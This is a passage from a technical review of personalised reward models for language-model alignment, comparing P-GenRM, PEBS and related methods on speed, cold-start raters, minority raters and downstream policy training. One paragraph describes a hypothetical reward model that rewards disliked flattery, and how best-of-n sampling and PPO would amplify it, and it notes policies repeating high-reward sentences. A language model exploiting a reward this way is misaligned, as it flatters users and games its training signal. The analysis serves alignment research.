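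The P-GenRM paper also reports that its model is faster than earlier personalised methods. SynthesizeMe with a fine-tuned 8B reward model took 24 min 10 s, about a minute longer than P-GenRM's slowest setting. However, SynthesizeMe writes each rater's persona once and can then reuse it. If the reported time includes writing the personas, SynthesizeMe would compare more favourably for raters with hundreds of new responses to score. The time for o3 (1 h 25 min 45 s) is even less comparable, because it ran through a cloud service limited to 40 simultaneous requests.

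A developer choosing between P-GenRM and PEBS would want to compare their speed with that of an ordinary scalar reward model, but the timing table doesn't include one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that writing an evaluation may be slower than producing a number directly. If each response and its prompt came to 300 tokens, a scalar model would read 600 tokens for a pair and write none, compared with 2,600 tokens for one P-GenRM evaluation and 32,400 for 24. The computation for the PEBS correction is negligible compared with any of these.

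The gap in compute may widen when there are many candidates. A scalar model scores 16 responses in 16 passes and puts them all on one scale. P-GenRM usually scores two responses at a time and chooses its criteria separately for each evaluation, so a 7.5 from one pair isn't necessarily better than a 7.2 from another. A knockout tournament would avoid that problem but would need 15 comparisons, or 360 evaluations in the best setting. Scoring all 16 in one prompt would take less compute, if the model can do it reliably.

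### Using both

The simplest way to combine the two methods would be to fit PEBS's lines to P-GenRM's totals, which nobody appears to have tested. The offset correction should keep most of its value, because it doesn't depend on the rewards. Whether the slope correction would still help depends on how closely P-GenRM's totals follow the sizes of people's preferences, and its training never rewards matching those sizes. In a fair test, the three past choices in each prompt would have to come from the calibration conversations too, because otherwise P-GenRM's input could contain information about the withheld conversation.

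Calibration would take a lot of compute by PEBS's standards. P-GenRM would have to evaluate the responses that each rater has already scored, about 34,000 pairs for PRISM. At 24 GPU-seconds per pair, that is roughly 230 GPU-hours, though using the hardware more fully should reduce this. The developer would have to repeat the evaluation after every change to the model.

A cheaper combination would keep the scalar reward model and use the prototypes only to improve the shrinkage. PEBS could pull each rater's slope towards the average slope of the rater's prototype instead of the population's:

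$$\hat\alpha_j = \omega_j\,\hat\alpha_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\alpha_{k(j)}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau_{\text{within}}^2}{\tau_{\text{within}}^2 + V_j}.$$

Here $k(j)$ is the prototype of rater $j$, and $\tau_{\text{within}}^2$ is the variance of slopes among raters who share a prototype. Offsets would work the same way. If the prototypes are unrelated to how people score, the variance within them is the same as in the whole population, and the method gives nearly the same results as PEBS. If everyone in a prototype scores identically, $\omega_j$ is zero and the method uses one line per prototype, as Raj's prototype method seems to do.

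If prototypes explained 30% of the variance in offsets (an invented figure), the typical error in the offset would fall from 7.2 points to 6.6 for a rater with six ratings, and from 3.3 to 3.2 for a rater with 46. The second improvement is smaller because the rater's own scores already largely determine the estimate.

Raj also sees PEBS as one part of a larger system, with a separate component to improve pair accuracy. His example is disagreement within an ensemble of reward models trained in slightly different ways. That can flag responses whose rewards are unreliable, but it uses no information about the individual rater, so it couldn't learn that Bo prefers gentle advice. A component that takes the rater's past choices as input, as P-GenRM does, would suit the purpose better.

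## How well do the methods serve raters with few ratings or unusual views?

In their developers' tests, P-GenRM needed about three past choices from a rater, and PEBS about five ratings, to predict better than a model that ignores who the rater is. A PRISM participant would usually supply enough for either method within one conversation. Raters with unusual views are harder to serve, because both methods use information about other people to fill gaps in a rater's record. The published averages don't show how often this leads to wrong predictions.

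### How much data a new rater has to provide

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the 8B version of P-GenRM on Chatbot Arena with one to four past choices per rater.

| Past choices | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.78% ± 2.66 |
| 2 | 64.62% ± 2.07 |
| 3 | 72.68% ± 1.85 |
| 4 | 72.50% ± 1.64 |

The pooled model scores 67.21% on this dataset, so a developer would probably do better to use it for someone with only one past choice. For someone with two past choices, the difference is within the standard errors.

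Zhang and colleagues attribute the jump at three past choices to the fact that one choice may be a one-off and two can't establish a pattern. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because P-GenRM can also learn widely shared tastes, which don't require a rater's record. With one past choice, it should therefore come close to the pooled model, but it falls 7 points short. Perhaps training with one choice went badly, or the model gives that choice too much weight. Running the three-choice model with fewer choices, or none, would help to separate these explanations.

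Raj found that PEBS beat the population calibrator from five ratings onwards but did worse at around three. Fitting a separate line for each rater without shrinkage matched the population calibrator only at 20 ratings. In Chen and colleagues' test, PAL needed about 20 choices to serve new raters as well as known ones, but those raters differed only in whether they preferred long or short summaries.

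The threshold of five ratings may be too low for real newcomers, because Raj used random folds. A newcomer's first five ratings usually come from one conversation, whose subject can raise or lower all five. If scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 10 points, PEBS would remove about 29% of the expected squared error in the rater's offset after five ratings from one conversation, instead of 51%. Variation of that size would explain why PEBS gains less on new conversations.

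### Why PEBS can do worse with three ratings

A correctly chosen shrinkage weight can't cause the dip at three ratings, although Raj attributes the dip to the trade-off in that weight. Ignoring the rater means setting the weight to 0, and the best weight always has a lower expected error than that. Under the error formula used to derive the weight, a wrong weight does worse than ignoring the rater only if it is more than twice the best weight.

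On Raj's estimates for PRISM, the best offset weight after three ratings is 0.39, so PEBS's offset would be worse than the population's only if its weight were above 0.77. The best slope weight is only about 0.12 (for a reward variance of 1), so any weight above 0.25 makes the slope worse than the population's.

The dip therefore suggests that PEBS estimated the variances badly, probably those of the slopes. Raj doesn't test this explanation, which assumes that he re-estimated the variances from the same three ratings per rater. If someone's three responses have nearly equal rewards, their fitted slope can be very large, and a few such raters can dominate the estimate of how much slopes vary. For normally distributed rewards, the average sampling variance of the slopes has no finite expected value with three ratings per rater, but it does with four or more. This would be consistent with the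 dip disappearing by five ratings per rater.

Raj reports a separate test in which the gain never fell as raters supplied more ratings. The two results conflict unless that test started with more than three ratings per rater.

If poor variance estimates are the cause, a developer could avoid the dip by estimating the variances from raters with many ratings and applying them to new raters. A single rating would then get an offset weight of 0.17, and PEBS should improve on the population line immediately, though only by 1% or 2%.

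### P-GenRM's test on new users

Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on new users with LaMP-QA, a set of questions from Stack Exchange sites. Six language models answered each question. Three language models then scored the answers against a rubric of what the user wanted, and the total scores gave a reference ranking of the six. Each reward model received three items from a user's history and scored the same answers. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each reward model's ranking of the six and the reference ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

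| Reward model | Arts | Personal life | Society | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-GenRM 8B (Ind-8, Pro-4) | 0.543 | 0.714 | 0.657 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.600 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| SynthesizeMe 8B | 0.486 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.486 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.524 |

P-GenRM's lead over a model about 30 times its size is smaller than it looks. Each correlation compares two rankings of six models, so it equals $1-\sum d^2/35$, where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The sum is always even, so the correlation changes in steps of 2/35, about 0.057. P-GenRM is one step ahead on two subsets and one step behind on the third. Swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking can change the correlation by one step. A random ordering would score at least 0.714, the highest value in the table, about 7% of the time.

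Language models, not the users, produced the reference ranking. Two of the three judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also generated some of the answers. More importantly, the ranking combines all the users in a subset. A reward model that ignored the user but could distinguish strong language models from weak ones might still score well, so the test can't show whether P-GenRM adapts to a new person. Ranking the six answers separately for each user would be a better test.

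### An unusual rater under both methods

Suppose a new rater, Cleo, scores responses 25 points lower than the average rater would. By Raj's estimates, about one rater in 100 is at least that strict. Cleo also likes moral advice that draws on scripture, which few other raters want.

After six ratings, PEBS gives the rater's own average a weight of 0.56. Even if that average is exactly right, PEBS lowers her predicted scores by only 13.9 points, which leaves them 11.1 points too high.

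Cleo now asks P-GenRM's system whether she should forgive her brother. The evaluations based on her own choices average 7.4 for an answer that quotes scripture and 6.9 for a secular one. Her preference description also mentions warm, practical advice, so P-GenRM matches her with raters who want the same. Their evaluations average 5.8 for the scriptural answer and 7.3 for the secular one. P-GenRM adds the averages and ranks the secular answer higher, by 14.2 to 13.2.

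After 46 ratings, PEBS's error for Cleo in the same case falls to 2.4 points. More ratings won't change which answer PEBS ranks first, however, except in the rare case of a negative slope. With more ratings, P-GenRM would still use three choices per evaluation and give similar raters the same weight, although a developer could leave those raters out.

### Who loses from shrinkage?

Cleo gets only part of the correction she needs, but the population calibrator would give her none. The table shows the typical error, in points, in a rater's offset after six ratings.

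| True distance from the average rater | Population calibrator | PEBS | Separate line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 25 | 25 | 12.3 | 9.6 |

Compared with the population calibrator, PEBS helps extreme raters most. It tends to hurt raters within 6 points of the average, because the population's offset already suited them and six noisy ratings pull their predictions away from it. PEBS serves extreme raters worse only when compared with a separate line fitted to each rater. After six ratings, this affects raters more than about 18 points from the average, or roughly 9% of raters.

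On PRISM, PEBS improved predictions for 1,002 raters (71.9%) and worsened them for 392 (28.1%), compared with the population calibrator. Most of the 392 are probably ordinary raters whose calibration ratings were misleading, or whose held-out ratings made PEBS look worse by chance, though Raj attributes the worse predictions to the effect of shrinkage on rare, truly extreme raters. A more relevant comparison is with separate lines, which PEBS did not beat for 22.7% of raters. Raj doesn't report whether those raters were extreme.

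He notes that shrinkage could affect minorities more if they tend to give fewer ratings, and recommends auditing minority raters where extreme views matter. The gain was stable across 34 subsets of PRISM, including some demographic ones. This is mildly reassuring about groups but not about individuals, and the subsets contain nobody with fewer than six ratings.

### Accuracy by group

To check whether P-GenRM neglects small groups, Zhang and colleagues calculated its PRISM accuracy separately for each of the 50 prototypes. The average over prototypes, which counts one with 18 samples as much as one with 930, was 65.21%, and the average over samples was 65.32%. They conclude that P-GenRM doesn't favour the majority.

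The comparison with other models supports P-GenRM, whose accuracy hardly changes whether it is averaged over samples or over groups. The pooled 70B model's accuracy falls from 63.44% over samples to 60.64% over groups, so it seems to do worse on less common kinds of preference.

Accuracy in individual groups ranged from 58.06% to 75.08%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Much of that variation could be chance, because half the groups have 105 samples or fewer, and at that size chance alone can give a standard deviation of nearly 5 points. The results show no clear sign of a badly served group, but the samples are too small to detect a difference of a few points.

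A good average for a group can still hide individuals whom the model serves badly. Suppose 90 of a group's 100 samples come from raters who share a view and 10 come from raters who hold the opposite view. If P-GenRM is right 70% of the time for the first set and 20% for the second, the group's accuracy is 65%, and averaging over groups won't reveal the low accuracy for the second set. This is a real risk with P-GenRM because it forms the groups from descriptions it generates itself. If it misses what is unusual about Cleo, it puts her in a group with people who don't share her views.

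### Accuracy for individual raters

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy separately for each rater on PRISM. Their model gives each rater personal weights on two shared reward functions. It learns starting weights that one small update should adapt to a new rater, and training puts more emphasis on raters whose preferences it predicts badly. They trained on half of 1,287 raters and tested on both halves, repeating this with 20 random splits.

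Their model reached 64.9% for new raters, compared with 64.2% for a pooled model. GPO and VPL scored about the same as the pooled model here, though they scored far below it in the P-GenRM tests. New raters did about as well as known ones under every method, but this is less impressive because personalisation added so little for either group.

For the worst-served tenth of new raters, accuracy was 37.9%, below chance. Cai and colleagues attribute such results to unusual or inconsistent preferences. However, each rater has few test pairs, so some will look badly served through bad luck. Raj extracted about 19 pairs per PRISM participant, so half of each participant's pairs would be about ten. The last column of the table shows what would happen if every rater had ten independent test pairs and the model's true accuracy were 65% for all of them.

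| New raters | Reported accuracy | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64.9% | 65% |
| Worst half | 53.2% | 53% |
| Worst fifth | 43.9% | 44% |
| Worst tenth | 37.9% | 37% |

The match is close enough that the reported figures are no evidence of a badly served minority. They don't rule one out, because the number of test pairs is an estimate. A better test would find the raters with the lowest accuracy on half of their test pairs, then measure their accuracy on the other half. If it stayed low, that would suggest a real failure rather than bad luck.

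Removing the extra emphasis on hard raters lowered accuracy for the worst tenth by only 0.7 points. This may be because a high loss is mostly due to chance, in which case emphasising those raters partly means fitting noise.

### When a minority really does disagree

The clearest evidence that personalised models can fail raters with minority preferences comes from a simulation. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) simulated 500 users who each preferred one of five writing styles. Two styles accounted for 85% of the users, and the other three for 5% each. The table includes P-RLHF, an earlier method that learns a vector for each user.

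| Model | Minority users | Majority users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 31.47% | 78.76% | 71.67% |
| VPL | 30.91% | 77.18% | 70.24% |
| P-RLHF | 69.67% | 78.40% | 77.09% |
| PAFO | 74.47% | 78.72% | 78.08% |

VPL was 70% accurate overall but less than 50% accurate for minority users, which is worse than random guessing. On a second simulated dataset, GPO scored 34.00% for the minority and the pooled model scored 56.67%, so a personalised model can serve users with unusual views worse than one that doesn't personalise.

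PAFO first trains a pooled model on data from all users, then fine-tunes a copy for each minority group. Finally, it trains a single model to reproduce the reward difference that the model for each user's group gives to each pair. Developers need group labels only during training. For minority users, PAFO scores 43 points higher than the pooled model, which is the gain Zhao and colleagues emphasise, and 5 points higher than P-RLHF.

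These simulated users have stable tastes and clear group membership, and the tests use the same users as the training data. In practice, developers would first have to find the groups. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes doing this without labels, by assigning each user to the majority or minority group whose model better predicts their dialogues. Neither P-GenRM nor PEBS has a published test on a known minority of this kind.

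### Asking new raters instead of waiting

P-GenRM draws its three choices at random, and PEBS uses whatever ratings it receives. A system could learn faster by choosing its questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user the most informative questions and infers the rest of the profile. It matched users' true preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and needed 2.5 to 15 times fewer interactions.

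*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that its model was more accurate for new users than reward factorization, even with a single example. A high score after one example might only mean that the model predicts shared tastes well. Testing it with no examples would show whether this is the case.

Using correlations to infer preferences that Cleo wasn't asked about carries the same risk as matching her with similar raters. If most people who want warm advice also want secular advice, the system may predict that she does too, unless one of its few questions is about religion.

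## Does better prediction of raters produce a better-trained model?

More accurate reward models probably produce better language models on average, but the link looks too weak to justify choosing a method by held-out prediction alone. Zhang and colleagues trained language models with P-GenRM, and Raj did so with PEBS. Both report gains, but their comparisons can't show that modelling individual raters caused the gains.

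### How scores enter training

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and GRPO both have the policy, which is the language model in training, write responses, and then make the high-scoring ones more likely. PPO compares each response's reward with the reward that a second network expected. GRPO, the algorithm behind P-GenRM's own reinforcement learning stage, uses the average for a group of responses instead. If response $i$ has reward $R_i$, its advantage is

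$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

and a response with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses instead. With $\pi$ for the policy's probabilities and $\pi_0$ for the starting model's, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\kappa\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

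where $y^+$ is the chosen response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\kappa$ a constant. A separate reward model can decide which response counts as chosen, but its scores don't appear in the formula. Raj writes that DPO uses reward scores as scalars, which is misleading here, because the rewards in DPO's loss are the log ratios above.

Ordinary DPO uses only the order of the scores, though variants can also weight pairs by the size of the gap in reward. GRPO uses the relative sizes of the gaps within a group, but its normalisation removes the effect of any straight-line correction with a positive slope. For example, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 give advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. A PEBS line with slope 8 and offset 60 turns the rewards into 68, 60 and 52, but the advantages stay the same. PEBS therefore has no effect on GRPO if each group of responses belongs to one rater.

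It can affect PPO. With the usual penalty for drift from the starting model, set to strength $\kappa$, the best possible policy gives response $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\kappa}.$$

When $r$ is replaced with $\alpha r + \beta$, the offset $\beta$ multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels. The slope $\alpha$ has the same effect as dividing the penalty by $\alpha$, so Ada's slope of 1.5 would let the policy move further from its starting point than Bo's slope of 0.5 would.

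Offsets can also matter when training normalises rewards across several raters, because a strict rater's favourite response may then look worse than a generous rater's least favourite. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) deliberately use group averages, replacing GRPO's mean and standard deviation with running values for all rewards from users with similar preferences. Suppose such a group's rewards average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and two new responses earn 0.30 and 0.32. GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, which encourages the second, while the modified version gives −2.0 and −1.8, which discourages both. When an 8B model had to pick a user's next film from four candidates, the modification raised accuracy from 63.79% to 65.77%.

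### Pair accuracy and guided writing

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether reward models with higher pair accuracy also steer a language model better. They didn't train policies with the rewards, because they consider doing so for every user too expensive. They used reward-guided decoding, in which the language model stays fixed and the reward influences each token as the model writes. A candidate token $v$, following the prompt and the text so far, gets the score

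$$\log\pi(v) + \lambda\,r(v),$$

and the system picks the candidate with the highest score.

Their main measure, policy accuracy, is how often the user's preferred response gets the higher total when these scores are added up for each of two existing responses. It doesn't test whether the system writes good responses. On a dataset of summaries with simple style preferences, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between pair accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the language model. At 0.08, whichever of two reward models has the higher pair accuracy also has the higher policy accuracy about 54% of the time, and at 0.31 about 65%. On PRISM, τ was 0.17 to 0.29. Raj attributes the 0.08 to 0.31 range to the wrong dataset.

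Two methods with fairly similar pair accuracy can differ widely in policy accuracy. LoRE, which gives each user a mixture of shared reward functions, had a pair accuracy of 82.6% on the summaries and a policy accuracy of about 81%. A simple baseline with a small network for each user had a pair accuracy of 77.8% but a policy accuracy of 53%. The language model scored 62% to 65% with no reward, so guiding it with the baseline's reward made it worse.

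The published correlations may understate the link. Only eight methods have both measures, and if the two were unrelated, τ would still have a standard deviation of 0.29 by chance. The PRISM comparison also used only one test pair from each of 139 users. Recalculating τ from the averages that Rezk and colleagues publish, using each reward model's accuracy on the full PRISM test set, gives 0.21 for the smallest language model and 0.50 for the largest. Even at 0.50, choosing the method with the more accurate reward model would be wrong in one comparison out of four.

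Unlike PPO and GRPO, guided decoding also requires a useful reward for an unfinished sentence. Most reward models learn only from complete responses. P-GenRM would be impractical here because it would have to write an evaluation for every candidate token. PEBS would only change the weight $\lambda$ for each rater.

### What the models write

Rezk and colleagues also built Pref-LaMP, which tests the generated text itself, using researchers' abstracts and the titles they wrote for them. With a 7B language model, a pooled reward with 85% pair accuracy produced titles with a ROUGE-1 score of 45.96, while LoRE, with 66% pair accuracy, produced titles that scored 45.97. Across all methods and language model sizes, τ between pair accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative, from −0.11 to −0.15.

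This is weaker evidence about personal taste than it seems. The pooled reward ranked titles as well as the best personalised reward, so the right title apparently depends little on who the researcher is. Scores as close as 45.96 and 45.97 also suggest that the two rewards led to much the same text, so any difference in their accuracy could have had little effect.

Putting a researcher's most relevant past examples in the prompt, without a reward model, raised the score to 48.90. Rezk and colleagues recommend this method for language models with at least 3B parameters. It is a sensible baseline for any personalised reward because it uses the same data and needs no training.

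Their results are also a reason not to evaluate titles with the reward model that guided them. The pooled reward ranked the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although word overlap had barely improved. Another reward ranked its own guided titles higher 99.8% of the time, even though overlap had fallen slightly.

### Evidence from trained policies

Ma and colleagues used each of six general reward models to train a 0.5B language model with PPO. A larger language model then scored the results against each user's rubric. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the reward models' accuracy on three test sets and the quality of the results, for PPO and for best-of-16 sampling from the model before PPO training.

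| Test set | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PersonalRewardBench, PRISM | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The first two rows matter most for P-GenRM because its accuracy figures come from those test sets. However, six models are too few to distinguish any of these correlations from zero or from each other. Ma and colleagues call the rankings statistically robust because they measured each model's accuracy on about 1,000 pairs per domain, which makes each accuracy precise but doesn't add models to the comparison. Their own test set also has an advantage because the judge used the same rubrics that define that test set's correct answers. None of the six reward models was personalised.

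Other results suggest that accuracy does help. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) reports that better pooled reward models led to better alignment. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same for personalised rewards, with simulated raters. With fewer than ten answers from a rater, reward factorization predicted preferences 10% to 15% better than a pooled reward. Responses optimised for its rewards also won more often against the original model's, by around 10% on PRISM and over 25% on raters with invented traits. A reward that captures large, consistent differences between raters can evidently improve the output, but it is less clear that a gain of two or three points in pair accuracy would.

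### Why a more accurate reward can train a worse model

Pair accuracy counts every pair equally, but training favours whichever responses score highest. Suppose a reward model ranks all ordinary responses correctly but gives its top score to a kind of flattery that raters dislike and that appears in 1% of responses. It is still 98% accurate on random pairs. Best-of-16 sampling would return a flattering response 15% of the time, and best-of-100 sampling 63%. PPO could do worse, because each update makes flattery more common in the next set of samples. A reward model that makes random mistakes on close pairs might be only 90% accurate and still train a better policy.

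*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports a real case of this, where one version of a personalised reward model gave worse results as it chose from more candidates. Cai and colleagues warn that the danger may be greater for personalised rewards, because a reward learned from a few of one person's choices is easier to misspecify. Picking the training run with the highest reward won't help. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that both PPO and a version of DPO that trains on the policy's own responses can end up repeating near-identical, high-reward sentences.

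Held-out prediction is therefore useful for ruling out poor reward models, but developers shouldn't choose between good ones based on small differences. RMSE is a worse guide than pair accuracy. Most of PEBS's reduction in RMSE comes from offsets, which cancel when training compares responses for the same rater. A developer with two or three promising methods should train a small policy with each and have people, or at least a judge not used in training, compare the results.

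### Policies trained with P-GenRM

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B separately with GRPO and DPO on the Chatbot Arena part of PersonalRewardBench. P-GenRM scored the policy's responses for GRPO, but only labelled the better response in each pair for DPO. At test time, the policies received a user's past choices and wrote responses to suit that user. Three language models rated the responses for personal fit from 1 to 5.

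| Policy | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 3.16 | 2.91 | 2.80 | 2.954 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untuned | 3.34 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 3.156 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, untuned | 3.44 | 3.14 | 3.04 | 3.214 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 3.45 | 3.17 | 3.33 | 3.316 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 3.51 | 3.26 | 3.30 | 3.354 |

Training raised the 8B model's score by 0.36 to 0.40, and all three judges scored it higher than before. Its lead over much larger models is less certain. The DPO policy leads Qwen2.5 72B by 0.28 points with Gemini as the judge, but by only 0.03 with Claude and 0.01 with GPT-4o. The GRPO policy's lead varies less, at 0.26, 0.12 and 0.08 respectively.

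Zhang and colleagues call the advantage statistically significant because the confidence intervals don't overlap. Those intervals come from five repeats of the evaluation, apparently of the same trained policies, so they don't include the variation that would come from training again or testing on other users.

The more serious omission is an 8B policy trained in the same way with a pooled reward. Such a policy would also learn what Chatbot Arena users generally like, and the judges might rate it just as highly. For DPO, an even simpler baseline would be to train on the users' actual choices. One could also give the trained policy another user's history and ask the judges to rate the responses for the original user. If the scores barely fell, most of the gain would be in general quality.

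The test answers one of the objections from guided decoding. The untuned models apparently received the user's past choices too, so the 8B model improved on prompting alone.

### Policies trained with PEBS

Raj describes his PPO test in a single sentence. He trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from Skywork, an existing 8B reward model. With the uncorrected reward, training collapsed once the KL value, presumably the policy's distance from its starting point, reached 1.0. With the PEBS correction, training did not collapse, and a judge's scores favoured the corrected version by 2.16. He registered the test in advance and reports that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. But he doesn't name the judge or its scale, define collapse, give the number of runs, or explain whose calibration lines he applied to which responses.

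Each rater's separate line matters because a single line for everybody couldn't change the best policy at a given distance from the starting model. Its slope would act like a weaker or stronger drift penalty, so the raw reward with a different penalty would have the same best policy. The benefit must come from differences between raters' lines, or from training being more stable when rewards are smaller or larger. Multiplying the raw reward by a constant, so that its spread matched the corrected reward's, would distinguish between these explanations.

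In his second test, Raj relabelled PRISM pairs using the PEBS-corrected reward and trained new policies on them with DPO. He reports that pair accuracy on users outside the training data rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama-3-8B in one run, and by an average of 12.90 points for Mistral-7B over seven runs (95% confidence interval 11.97 to 13.82).

Calibration alone can't change pair accuracy when slopes are positive, but retraining with DPO can, because it changes the model's weights. The new policy's log ratios may rank responses differently from the old rewards, especially on prompts that weren't in the training data.

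That explains how accuracy could rise, but not why PEBS would cause the rise. If both responses in a pair belong to the same rater, the corrected reward gives the same labels as the uncorrected one, except for the single PRISM rater with a negative slope. Unless Raj also used the size of the gap between rewards, for instance to drop close pairs, relabelling with the uncorrected reward should give almost identical training data and the same gain.

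The gain could come from relabelling, which replaces inconsistent human choices with a reward model's more regular ones, or simply from training on PRISM. Raj doesn't say whether the baseline is an untrained model or one trained on the original labels. He also doesn't say whether the test labels are the users' own choices or come from the corrected reward. If they come from the corrected reward, higher accuracy would partly mean that the policy had copied the reward model. He doesn't mention giving the policy any information about the new users. Without it, the policy would rank responses the same way for all of them, and the improvement would be in a pooled model.
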